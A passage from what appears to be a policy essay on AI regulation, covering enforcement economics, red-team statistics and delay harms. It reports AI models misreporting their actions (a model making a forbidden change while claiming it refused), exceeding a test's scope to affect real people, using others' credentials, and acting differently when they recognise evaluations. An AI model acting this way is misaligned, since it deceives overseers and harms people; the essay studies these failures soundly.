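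If penalties rise faster than violations, weak enforcement can be a reason for a stricter standard. If the expected penalty is the square of the shortfall, firms add safety until the next unit would cost more than it saves in penalties. This leaves each firm *c*/2 units short, where *c* is its cost per unit of safety. If *c* averages 2, the average shortfall is 1, so an agency that wants average safety of 2 should set the standard at 3. Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies and concluded that the policies under recent environmental laws called for this kind of compensation.

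Heyes explains the difference by the principle of marginal deterrence. The size of the penalty affects whether a firm breaks a rule, but once it has decided to, only the extra penalty for a worse violation affects how far it goes. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill provides weak marginal deterrence, because a company that already faces dissolution for a model slightly over the limit faces no further penalty, as a company, for building one far over it.

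Bankruptcy limits bring back the original problem, since a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the agency catches one violator in ten and each firm has assets of 60. The expected penalty then cannot exceed 6, even if the law sets it at 3 per unit. At any stringency above *s* = 2, a firm that does nothing expects to pay 6, and the table above applies again.

Companies can also lower this ceiling. Heyes describes "strategic subsidiarization", in which a corporation puts its riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets, and reports evidence that the practice is significant in the United States. An AI developer could do the same. Even if it didn't, it could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

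Cohen discusses two remedies. The government can penalise poor precautions before any harm occurs, because the necessary fine is then smaller and a firm is more likely to be able to pay it. It can also imprison individuals. The Sanders–Casar bill would do both, since it would punish people for developing or possessing a banned system even if the system had harmed no one.

Stricter standards can also worsen the behaviour of firms that are already in violation. In a 1989 model by Kambhu, which Heyes summarises, a firm can reduce its fine by improving its safety or by hiring lawyers. Suppose the fine is 10 per unit of shortfall and a firm falls 2 units short. Its lawyers reduce what it pays to 60 percent of the fine, so another unit of safety saves it 6. The government then tightens the standard by 3 units, which raises the full fine from 20 to 50. The firm now finds it worthwhile to hire better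 lawyers, who reduce what it pays to 30 percent. Another unit of safety then saves it only 3, so it provides less safety than before.

Kambhu's unambiguous result depends on a fine that rises in proportion to the violation, but companies have an incentive to litigate under other kinds of fines too. William Reilly, as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. Large AI companies can afford good lawyers, who would have many grounds to contest a rule whose central term has no agreed test.

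According to official figures, many firms nevertheless seem to comply even when the expected fine is trivial. Cohen reports that the EPA's median administrative fine in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000, yet average compliance in the American pulp and paper industry was 75 percent between 1982 and 1985. Firms may fear bad publicity, overestimate the chance of an inspection, or think they ought to obey the law. Agencies can also inspect past violators more often, which gives firms a reason to avoid a first offence.

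Some of this compliance may not be real. Agencies generally count a firm as compliant until they have shown that it isn't. Cohen and Heyes report different results from a 1979 study by the General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress. Cohen says that only 200 of 921 supposedly compliant sources of air pollution, or about 22 percent, actually complied, while Heyes says that only 3 percent did. On either account, the official compliance rates were far too high.

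The published fine for breaking an AI law probably understates what a well-known company would lose, because its reputation would also suffer. For a little-known company with no reputation to protect, the fine may be close to the whole penalty, and such a company might also be less careful.

### Inspection errors

Inspectors make mistakes, and the compliance condition has to allow for them. Let *q* be the probability of an inspection and *F* the fine. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the chance that an inspection wrongly finds a compliant firm in violation, and β the miss rate, the chance that it clears a violator. These are the false fail and the false pass of a compliance check. A firm that complies pays its compliance cost plus *q*α*F* in expected wrongful fines, while a violator expects to pay *q*(1 − β)*F*. Compliance is the cheaper option if

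cost of compliance ≤ *q*(1 − α − β)*F*

A false alarm weakens deterrence as much as a miss because a firm responds to the difference that compliance makes to its expected fine. Misses shrink that difference by reducing what violators pay, and false alarms shrink it by increasing what compliant firms pay. Suppose *q* × *F* is 10. The deterrent is 6 if inspectors miss 40 percent of violators and never accuse compliant firms, and it is also 6 if they catch every violator but accuse 40 percent of compliant firms. If both rates are 40 percent, it falls to 2. If the two rates add up to 100 percent, a firm is equally likely to be fined whether or not it complies, so no fine can deter violations.

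In the earlier example, a deterrent of 6 kept every firm compliant up to *s* = 2, but a deterrent of 2 does so only up to about *s* = 0.67. A legislature that sets a strict standard and relies on a poor test may therefore get little compliance, even if it inspects often and fines heavily. The accuracy of tests of AI systems matters for compliance as well as for safety.

A larger fine can restore deterrence, but compliant firms then pay more in wrongful fines. Suppose both error rates are 20 percent and the legislature wants a deterrent of 12. Then *q* × *F* must be 20, and each compliant firm expects to lose 4 to false alarms on top of its compliance costs. Some careful firms may leave the business. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, calls this "regulatory chill" and considers false alarms one of the strongest arguments against arbitrarily high penalties.

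False alarms can increase safety. A firm that can choose its exact level of emissions may cut them well below the limit, so that a measurement error is less likely to put it over. An AI developer might similarly add more safeguards than the law requires. Those extra safeguards don't protect the developer, however, if false alarms are equally likely no matter how safe the system is.

### When inspectors choose whom to inspect

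All these calculations treat the inspection rate as fixed, but inspectors usually have some choice about how to spend their time, and they gain little by visiting firms they expect to be compliant. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to violate and an inspector decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice.

Suppose a developer saves 6 by violating and pays a fine of 60 if the agency inspects it. An inspection costs the agency 1, and catching a violation is worth 10 to it. If the developer always complied, the agency would save its money and stop inspecting, and the developer would then violate. If the developer always violated, the agency would always inspect, and the developer would then comply. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, is one in which both act unpredictably:

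probability of inspection = saving from violation / fine = 6/60 = 10 percent

probability of violation = cost of inspection / value of catching a violator = 1/10 = 10 percent

The agency inspects at a rate that leaves the developer indifferent between complying and violating, and the developer violates at a rate that leaves the agency indifferent about whether to inspect. If the legislature doubles the fine to 120, inspections fall to 5 percent but violations stay at 10 percent. The higher fine makes the developer more cautious at first, but the agency responds by inspecting less, until the developer is as willing to violate as before.

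If a stricter standard raises the saving from violation to 12, the agency must inspect 20 percent of the time, but the developer still complies 90 percent of the time and now meets a higher standard. The compliance rate stays the same until the saving exceeds the fine, at which point the developer violates even if it is certain of an inspection. But less accurate inspections do increase violations. If an inspection misses half of violators, catching one takes twice as many visits and the violation rate doubles to 20 percent.

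The result about fines depends on the agency being free to choose how often it inspects. If the law fixed inspections at slightly over 10 percent, a fine of 60 would make the developer comply every time. S. 2938 comes close to fixing the rate, because every developer above its compute threshold would have to submit to testing. A ban that officials enforce at their discretion is closer to the inspection game. The result also weakens if the agency keeps the fines it collects, since a larger fine would then make each inspection more rewarding.

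*Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, a paper that Immordino and Pagano (2003) later revised, assumes a government that does commit to an enforcement budget. To secure compliance, the government must detect violations with a probability equal to the cost of compliance divided by the largest penalty a firm can pay. If that penalty is 60 and each unit of stringency (*s*) costs a firm 3, the government must detect 10 percent of violations at *s* = 2, 20 percent at *s* = 4 and 30 percent at *s* = 6. Since each extra percentage point of detection costs more than the last, the enforcement budget must grow faster than the standard.

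Immordino and Pagano therefore expect a government that cares about its citizens' welfare to choose milder standards if it is poor or its officials are corrupt. Their international data on environmental regulation show that pattern, although richer countries may also have stricter standards simply because their citizens care more about clean air.

The choice of standard can also change how large the fine should be. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* models a legislature that has to motivate people to take care and officials to look for violations. In this model, the largest possible fine may reduce welfare, even with the best available standard. Inspections can also affect whether firms hide what they do. In an earlier model that Heyes describes in his survey, more frequent inspections push firms towards technology that is hard to inspect, while more thorough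 inspections have the opposite effect. He concludes that agencies should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard theory suggests.

### Strict standards and the number of hazards regulated

Strict standards can also lead an agency to regulate fewer hazards. In a 1981 article on toxic substances, the policy scholar John Mendeloff argued that overregulation can cause underregulation, and Sunstein later listed the same effect among his "paradoxes of the regulatory state." If the law requires a very strict limit on each hazard, each new rule imposes large costs, so industry fights it harder and the agency needs more evidence to defend it. Officials also become reluctant to start new rules. The agency ends up with a few very strict rules and leaves many other hazards unregulated.

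The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to set limits on hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". Since many carcinogens have no known safe dose, a literal reading could have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. By 1990 the EPA had regulated only seven pollutants under this provision. Congress then listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to base its first round of limits on what the best-performing plants already achieved.

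Litigation delayed a stricter workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside in 1980 because OSHA had not shown that the old one posed a significant risk. Workers remained under the old limit until OSHA reissued the new one in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

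A calculation, again with invented figures, shows when the argument holds. An agency has 60 staff-years and faces 20 hazards, each of which causes 10 units of harm. A moderate rule takes 3 staff-years and removes 60 percent of a hazard's harm, while a strict one takes 12 and removes 95 percent. The agency can write 20 moderate rules and prevent 120 units of harm, or write 5 strict ones and prevent 47.5. Strict rules would do better only if each took less than about 1.6 times the staff time of a moderate one. But if one hazard causes 1,000 units of harm, the agency should regulate that hazard strictly, even if it has to neglect others. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think superintelligence is such a hazard.

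The argument also needs a standard for what counts as overregulation. Mendeloff's article usually uses the term for a stricter limit whose extra health benefit is too small to justify its extra cost. Judging that requires a monetary value for avoiding a death, and studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs produced values from about $200,000 to $5 million. A rule that cost $1 million per life saved would be far too strict under the lowest estimate but well worth its cost under the highest.

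A milder approach does not guarantee wider coverage. In 1989 OSHA set new or lower limits for 376 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately. Regulation can therefore be slow for reasons other than strict standards, including the evidence that courts require and the agency's budget.

What happens while an agency deliberates matters even more for AI. A chemical stays on the market until the agency regulates it, so delay favours the manufacturer. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, delay would instead prolong the restriction, and the resulting harm would count towards *H*(withheld). Mendeloff's argument applies more directly to laws that require officials to identify dangerous systems one at a time before restricting them.

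### Rules for general-purpose developers and specialists

One company often trains a general-purpose AI model that others adapt for hospitals, law firms or banks. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak safety rule that applies only to the companies that adapt the model can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

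The model has two kinds of player, a generalist that builds the underlying technology and specialists that adapt it. Most of the analysis involves one specialist. A regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither. The generalist then chooses how much to invest in safety and in performance. The specialist sees the resulting levels of each and can raise them but not lower them. The two companies share the product's revenue, which grows with both safety and performance. Either company may withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

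In the main worked example, the companies split the revenue equally. Write *b*₀ for the safety level the generalist reaches and *b*₁ for the final level. Leaving performance aside, the generalist's payoff from safety is

*b*₁/2 − *b*₀²

and the specialist's is

*b*₁/2 − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the final safety level is 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.4, which it already exceeds, the generalist can cut its contribution to zero, because the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. The specialist does the minimum, so final safety falls to 0.4, while the generalist's payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2.

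These equations give the following results for several rules. The payoffs include each company's earnings from performance, which are 0.1875 in every case.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
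| 0.35 | None | 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A minimum for the specialist alone reduces safety only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as usual. Above 0.5, the product has to be safer than it would have been without the rule, although the specialist bears the burden. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the specialist alone will reduce safety whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. Weak minimums for both companies can also reduce safety, but a minimum for the generalist alone does not.

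In the last row, where both companies face well-chosen minimums, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this with an informal promise, because once the generalist had invested more, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had agreed. The generalist would foresee this and invest less from the start. The rule lets each company rely on the other. The theorem for this case covers minimums slightly above what the market would produce, and requires that the costs of safety and performance not affect each other too strongly.

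Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different rules and revenue shares, and weak rules still backfired under all three methods they tried for bargaining over revenue. In an example with three specialists, from another version of the paper, a minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist raised safety without reducing performance.

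The model leaves out competition between generalists and between rival specialists in the same field. It also assumes that adaptation never makes a product less safe, though the paper acknowledges research in which further training weakened an AI model's safeguards. More important for strict rules, the model assumes strict penalties for non-compliance. No company sells a product that breaks the rule, and the regulator can apparently measure safety without error. Viscusi and Zeckhauser addressed what happens when those conditions fail.

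Viscusi, Zeckhauser and Jones ask whether a company will obey a rule, while Laufer and colleagues ask how companies will divide the work if all of them obey. The same standard can be too strict to get every company to comply and too weak to make a generalist do its share of the safety work. Raising it may stop the generalist from leaving safety to others, but may also lead a specialist to break the law.

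The worked example shows how large a penalty the best pair of minimums would need. If the generalist has reached 0.5, the specialist gains 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1.0, so a modest expected penalty keeps it compliant. The generalist would need a larger one because, if it expects the specialist to obey, it can gain about 0.22 by doing only enough to keep the specialist in business. That is about half of everything it earns under the rule.

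By this reasoning, enforcement should concentrate on the companies that train general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois already target these companies, but New York's maximum fine for a first violation is tiny compared with their revenue. A legislature that cannot threaten larger fines would have to set lower minimum safety standards. If it set the specialist's minimum below the level of safety the market already provides, the result could be less safety than with no law at all.

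## What testing before deployment can and cannot establish

Laufer and colleagues assume a regulator that can measure safety without error. Real evaluators test a model a limited number of times and count its failures. If they see none, they can infer that the failure rate is probably low, and how low depends mainly on the number of tests.

### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose a model fails in a share *h* of cases, and that the trials are independent, so that one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance that the model gets through *n* trials without failing is

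(1 − *h*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *h* at which this chance drops to 5 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would be rarer than one in 20. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly

*h* = 3/*n*

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model responds safely to all of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Given a million similar prompts, the model might still respond harmfully to as many as 5,700.

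A regulator also needs to know how much a clean result should change its mind. Kaur compares a dangerous model, which fails at rate *h*, with an acceptable one, which fails at a lower rate *rh*. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

*LR* = [(1 − *h*) / (1 − *rh*)]ⁿ

The new odds of danger are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 means the test result barely changes the odds.

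Kaur usually sets *r* at 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one. If the dangerous model fails on 1 percent of prompts, a run of 520 prompts without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.07. A regulator who started at a 50 percent chance of danger should then lower it to about 7 percent. If the dangerous model fails on 0.1 percent of prompts, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance of danger falls only to 44 percent.

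The same equation gives the number of trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen level τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *h*) / (1 − *rh*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*h*(1 − *r*)]

The right value of τ depends on the stakes. If a wrongful approval does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the system is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe, a regulator needs a τ of 0.01 before it can approve. Kaur's figures show how quickly the number of trials needed grows as failures become rarer.

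| Failure rate of the dangerous model | Chance that it passes 520 trials | Clean trials that halve the odds of danger | Clean trials that cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

For a harm that occurs in 1 percent of trials, passing a 520-prompt benchmark cuts the odds that a model is dangerous more than tenfold. If the harm occurs once in 10,000 trials, a dangerous model passes the same benchmark 95 percent of the time.

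Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that anyone can afford. Setting *n* to that number and τ to 0.5 gives a boundary of

*h* = 0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

Below this rate, even 100,000 clean trials do not halve the odds of danger. The boundary depends on the settings. It is about 9 in 100,000 for a regulator who wants the 100-fold reduction, while comparing the dangerous model with one that never fails lowers it to 0.7 in 100,000. Cheaper testing would lower it further. But a failure that occurs once in 100 million requests would still be far below the boundary, and a model that handled a billion requests a day would produce ten such failures in that time. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm lies below the boundary, because nobody has reliable estimates of how often such harms would occur.

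Kaur also argues that when harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a 1 percent rate with 520 prompts, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong. But both results point towards safety in that case, because the dangerous model should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times. When the question is whether a model can do something catastrophic at all, one reproducible failure shows that it can, while clean trials never show that it can't.

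These calculations overstate what real benchmarks can establish, because benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of just 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Tests meant to imitate attackers would be expected to differ from ordinary queries, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. Still, evaluators cannot use good behaviour on one kind of request to put a limit on failures with another unless they have reason to think the behaviour carries over.

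Regulators often lack the numbers for even the simplest of these calculations. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Why better tests help more than bigger ones

Adding prompts to a benchmark builds evidence slowly because each prompt helps only slightly to separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur's formula also covers expert testers who adapt as they go, in which case the two failure rates are the chances that the testers provoke harmful behavior in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one.

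Suppose a campaign by such testers succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs at a 0.1 percent rate. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, one failure has a ratio of only 0.67. Even five failures in separate campaigns have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. If the two success rates are equal, the result provides no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, just as a fine cannot deter violations when inspectors accuse compliant firms as often as violators.

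A regulator therefore learns little from a report that testers are good at breaking dangerous models unless it also knows how often they "break" acceptable ones. Developers can measure how often testers break dangerous models by using a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The regulator should count an entire campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

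Kaur invented the 90 and 10 percent figures for illustration, and it is unclear how close real testers come to them. The method is also hardest to apply to abilities that no model has yet shown, where the stakes are highest, because evaluators have no reference model on which to check their test.

### Agents that fail irregularly

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through software tools, for example by editing records or sending messages. It may do damage on one attempt at a task and none on the next, so testing each task once can easily miss the problem.

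In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Each run began with a fresh copy of the company's database. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state to find changes outside the agent's task that nobody could properly undo. Khurdi repeated every task at least eight times per model, and the whole study included 2,128 runs.

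In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a board to approve a change. All six model families sometimes caused damage on this task, but no model caused damage on every run of any task. Khurdi's main estimate comes from 13 model-task pairs in which the model caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs showed no damage 80 percent of the time. The figure was 57.5 percent for models that Khurdi had held back to confirm the result, but it rests on only five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set in advance.

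Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs of the task for a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once. But because 32 runs is a small sample, the true rate could be as low as 5.3 percent, in which case the auditor would need 55 runs.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An evaluator who ran the test only once would have had a 79 percent chance of missing this behaviour.

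Khurdi's conclusion that audits before deployment cannot certify agents is too strong for failures as frequent as these, because repeating a task 55 times is not expensive. The 80 percent figure does not describe ordinary office work, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain. The greater difficulty is that a deployed agent meets a vast range of tasks, and no auditor can repeat them all. A rule that requires a clean audit should at least specify how many times the auditor repeats each task.

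A testing requirement should specify what the auditor examines. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and wrote that it had refused. An auditor who graded only the model's written account would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

### Models that recognise tests

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of runs. UK AISI's figure is reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra.

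A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figure that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, which a regulator would need to know to correct the test results. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

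It is not obvious whether tests overstate or understate how safe a model is in use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that 24 could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance. They describe benchmark scores as optimistic, meaning that models are less safe in use than in tests. Some of their results don't fit that description. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18 percent. It fell to 13 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader, but to 12 percent when the prompt presented the situation as real.

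OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a similar surprise. Models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for ranking models, but a regulator cannot tell from a ranking whether the best model is safe enough.

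Doubt about whether a model behaves differently under test limits what any number of trials can establish. Suppose a regulator thinks that one in five dangerous models would behave well in every test they recognised, and that acceptable models always pass. A dangerous model is then at least a fifth as likely as an acceptable one to pass every trial, so a clean result can reduce the odds of danger at most fivefold, however many trials the evaluator runs. Kaur similarly argues that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it infers that it is under test, every later trial reflects that choice and adds little information.

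Mahran (2026) proves a more general result in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to make some distinction, but they can show that it is unable to only if the evaluator assumes that the model cooperates. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, and leaves open whether a given model could keep up the appearance of a weaker one. The result still matters for the burden of proof, because a prosecutor enforcing a ban on some capability can use testing to show that a system has it. If a developer must instead prove its system harmless, it may have to show that the capability is absent, and testing alone cannot do that.

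Test failures deserve more weight than passes for the same reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the July incident and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the setting is a simulation. The July attack was on real people, so a regulator would have been wrong to dismiss it as an artefact of a test.

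UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a more realistic test environment, which imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company and substantially reduces how often models consider that they might be under test. OpenAI cautions that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A test written into law would therefore become outdated faster than legislators usually revise laws.

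### What happens when a regulator relies on an imperfect test

An example with invented figures shows how these errors affect total risk. A regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 5 percent are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe | 855 | 95 | 950 |
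| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Only 1.2 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 5 percent of all models tested. But 70 percent of the models the regulator blocks are safe. This happens even with a fairly good test because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so wrongly failing a small share of the safe models blocks more safe models than dangerous ones.

Suppose all the models were equally popular before the screening, and harm from a dangerous model is proportional to its use. If everyone who used a blocked model switches to an approved one, total use stays the same and expected harm from dangerous models falls by 77 percent. But approval may also attract new users, such as hospitals and banks that would not use an untested model. Because one-fifth of the dangerous models remain, expected harm exceeds its original level if average use per approved model is more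 than five times what it was before. Total use would then be more than about 4.3 times what all 1,000 models had before.

Approval alone would rarely increase use fourfold. But false assurance can also make people less careful. If users of approved models stop taking their own precautions, and this doubles the harm from each use of a dangerous model, the break-even point falls to about 2.2 times the original use.

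When harms are rare, even a small increase in use after approval can outweigh the benefit of testing. Suppose the dangerous models fail once in 10,000 trials, the safe ones never fail, and the regulator approves any model that gets through 520 prompts without failing. The regulator then rejects only two or three of the 50 dangerous models. If approval increases total use by more than about 5 percent, expected harm is higher than with no test.

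A regulator might respond by requiring a second test. In the first example, a second test with the same error rates and independent errors would leave two dangerous models among about 770 approved. But if the ten dangerous models passed the first test because they behave well whenever they detect a test, the second might catch none of them. It would still block about 86 more safe models, so the dangerous share of approved models would rise slightly, to 1.3 percent.

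### Full proof, passed tests and safety cases

To meet Bloomington's demand for 99.9999 percent certainty, a regulator who starts from even odds must reduce the odds of danger a millionfold. If a dangerous system would fail once in 10,000 trials and an acceptable one half as often, this reduction takes about 276,000 independent trials without a failure. The regulator must also be sure that fewer than one in a million dangerous systems would behave well only because they recognised the test, a claim nobody can support for any advanced model.

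Requiring full proof that a general-purpose system will not cause rare catastrophic harms therefore amounts to banning it. The same requirement need not ban narrow systems. For example, an engineer can rule out many catastrophes from a program that only marks tumours on medical scans by checking what the program connects to. Some supporters of strict rules want the ban, but they should defend it as a ban and account for the harm caused by waiting for proof that may never come.

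A requirement to pass tests is easier to meet but provides only limited assurance. Its defenders can reply that common harms matter too, and that even a small benchmark like AdvBench detects them. A regulator that required such a test would stop many bad products at little cost, as long as it did not present the results as evidence about catastrophes.

Defenders of testing also point out that developers don't have to rely on a single test. In a safety case, a developer supports a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use with several kinds of evidence. OpenAI, for example, combines test scores with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

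Combining several sources of evidence can establish much more than enlarging one benchmark. If three independent sources each cut the odds of danger fivefold, together they cut them 125-fold, so a regulator who started at even odds would put the chance of danger at about 0.8 percent. But if all three would miss the same fifth of dangerous models, together they cut the odds only fivefold. An assessor should therefore ask what could make all the evidence wrong at once. For example, test scores and the results of auditor agents may both mislead if the model recognises that a setting is artificial. Records of real use are less prone to this problem.

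The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It notes that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, emerged only once staff were using the model and the company was monitoring it. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing their authorisation. A rule that applies only to public release would leave internal deployment, the first stage, unexamined.

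Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. UK AISI, where they work, told the British prime minister in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A safety case can justify approving one model for a stated use, but the developer would need a new one for a more capable successor, probably with different evidence.

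## Harm from delay and from withheld systems

A developer that needs a new safety case for each model also needs time to prepare it. Until it finishes, people go on using whatever the new model would have replaced. If the old product or practice is the more dangerous of the two, waiting does harm, roughly as follows:

net harm from delay = *T* × *u* × [*h*(old) − *h*(new)]

*T* is the length of the delay, *u* is the amount of use that would have switched to the new system per unit of time, and *h* is the harm per unit of use. If the new system is more dangerous, the result is negative and the delay prevents harm. Regulators often know *h*(old) well, but they know much less about *h*(new), because the best evidence about a system comes from using it, and the rule delays that use.

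The best data for this calculation are on self-driving cars. American operators must report their crashes, at least one publishes its mileage, and governments have for decades recorded the deaths and injuries caused by human drivers.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Write *d* for that rate and *c* for the car's. The distance that Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculate is

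*n* = *c* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*d* − *c*)]²

The two constants set the error rates. A car no safer than people would pass the test 5 percent of the time, and a car with the assumed advantage would pass 80 percent of the time. The years in the table are for a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the cars must show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
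|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) |
| Their own rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) |
| A rate below the human one, if they are really 20 percent safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |

The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small advantages are very hard to prove. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, the last test would take 215 billion miles using deaths as the measure. Large advantages take far less driving to prove. Over 580 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average, and would cause two or fewer only 5 percent of the time. A fleet 80 percent safer would stay within two deaths about 87 percent of the time.

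The 100-car fleet would need 26 years to drive even 580 million miles, so a rule that required proof about death rates before any public release would have amounted to a ban. Evaluators of AI models face the same obstacle when they test for rare failures. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

### Lives lost by waiting

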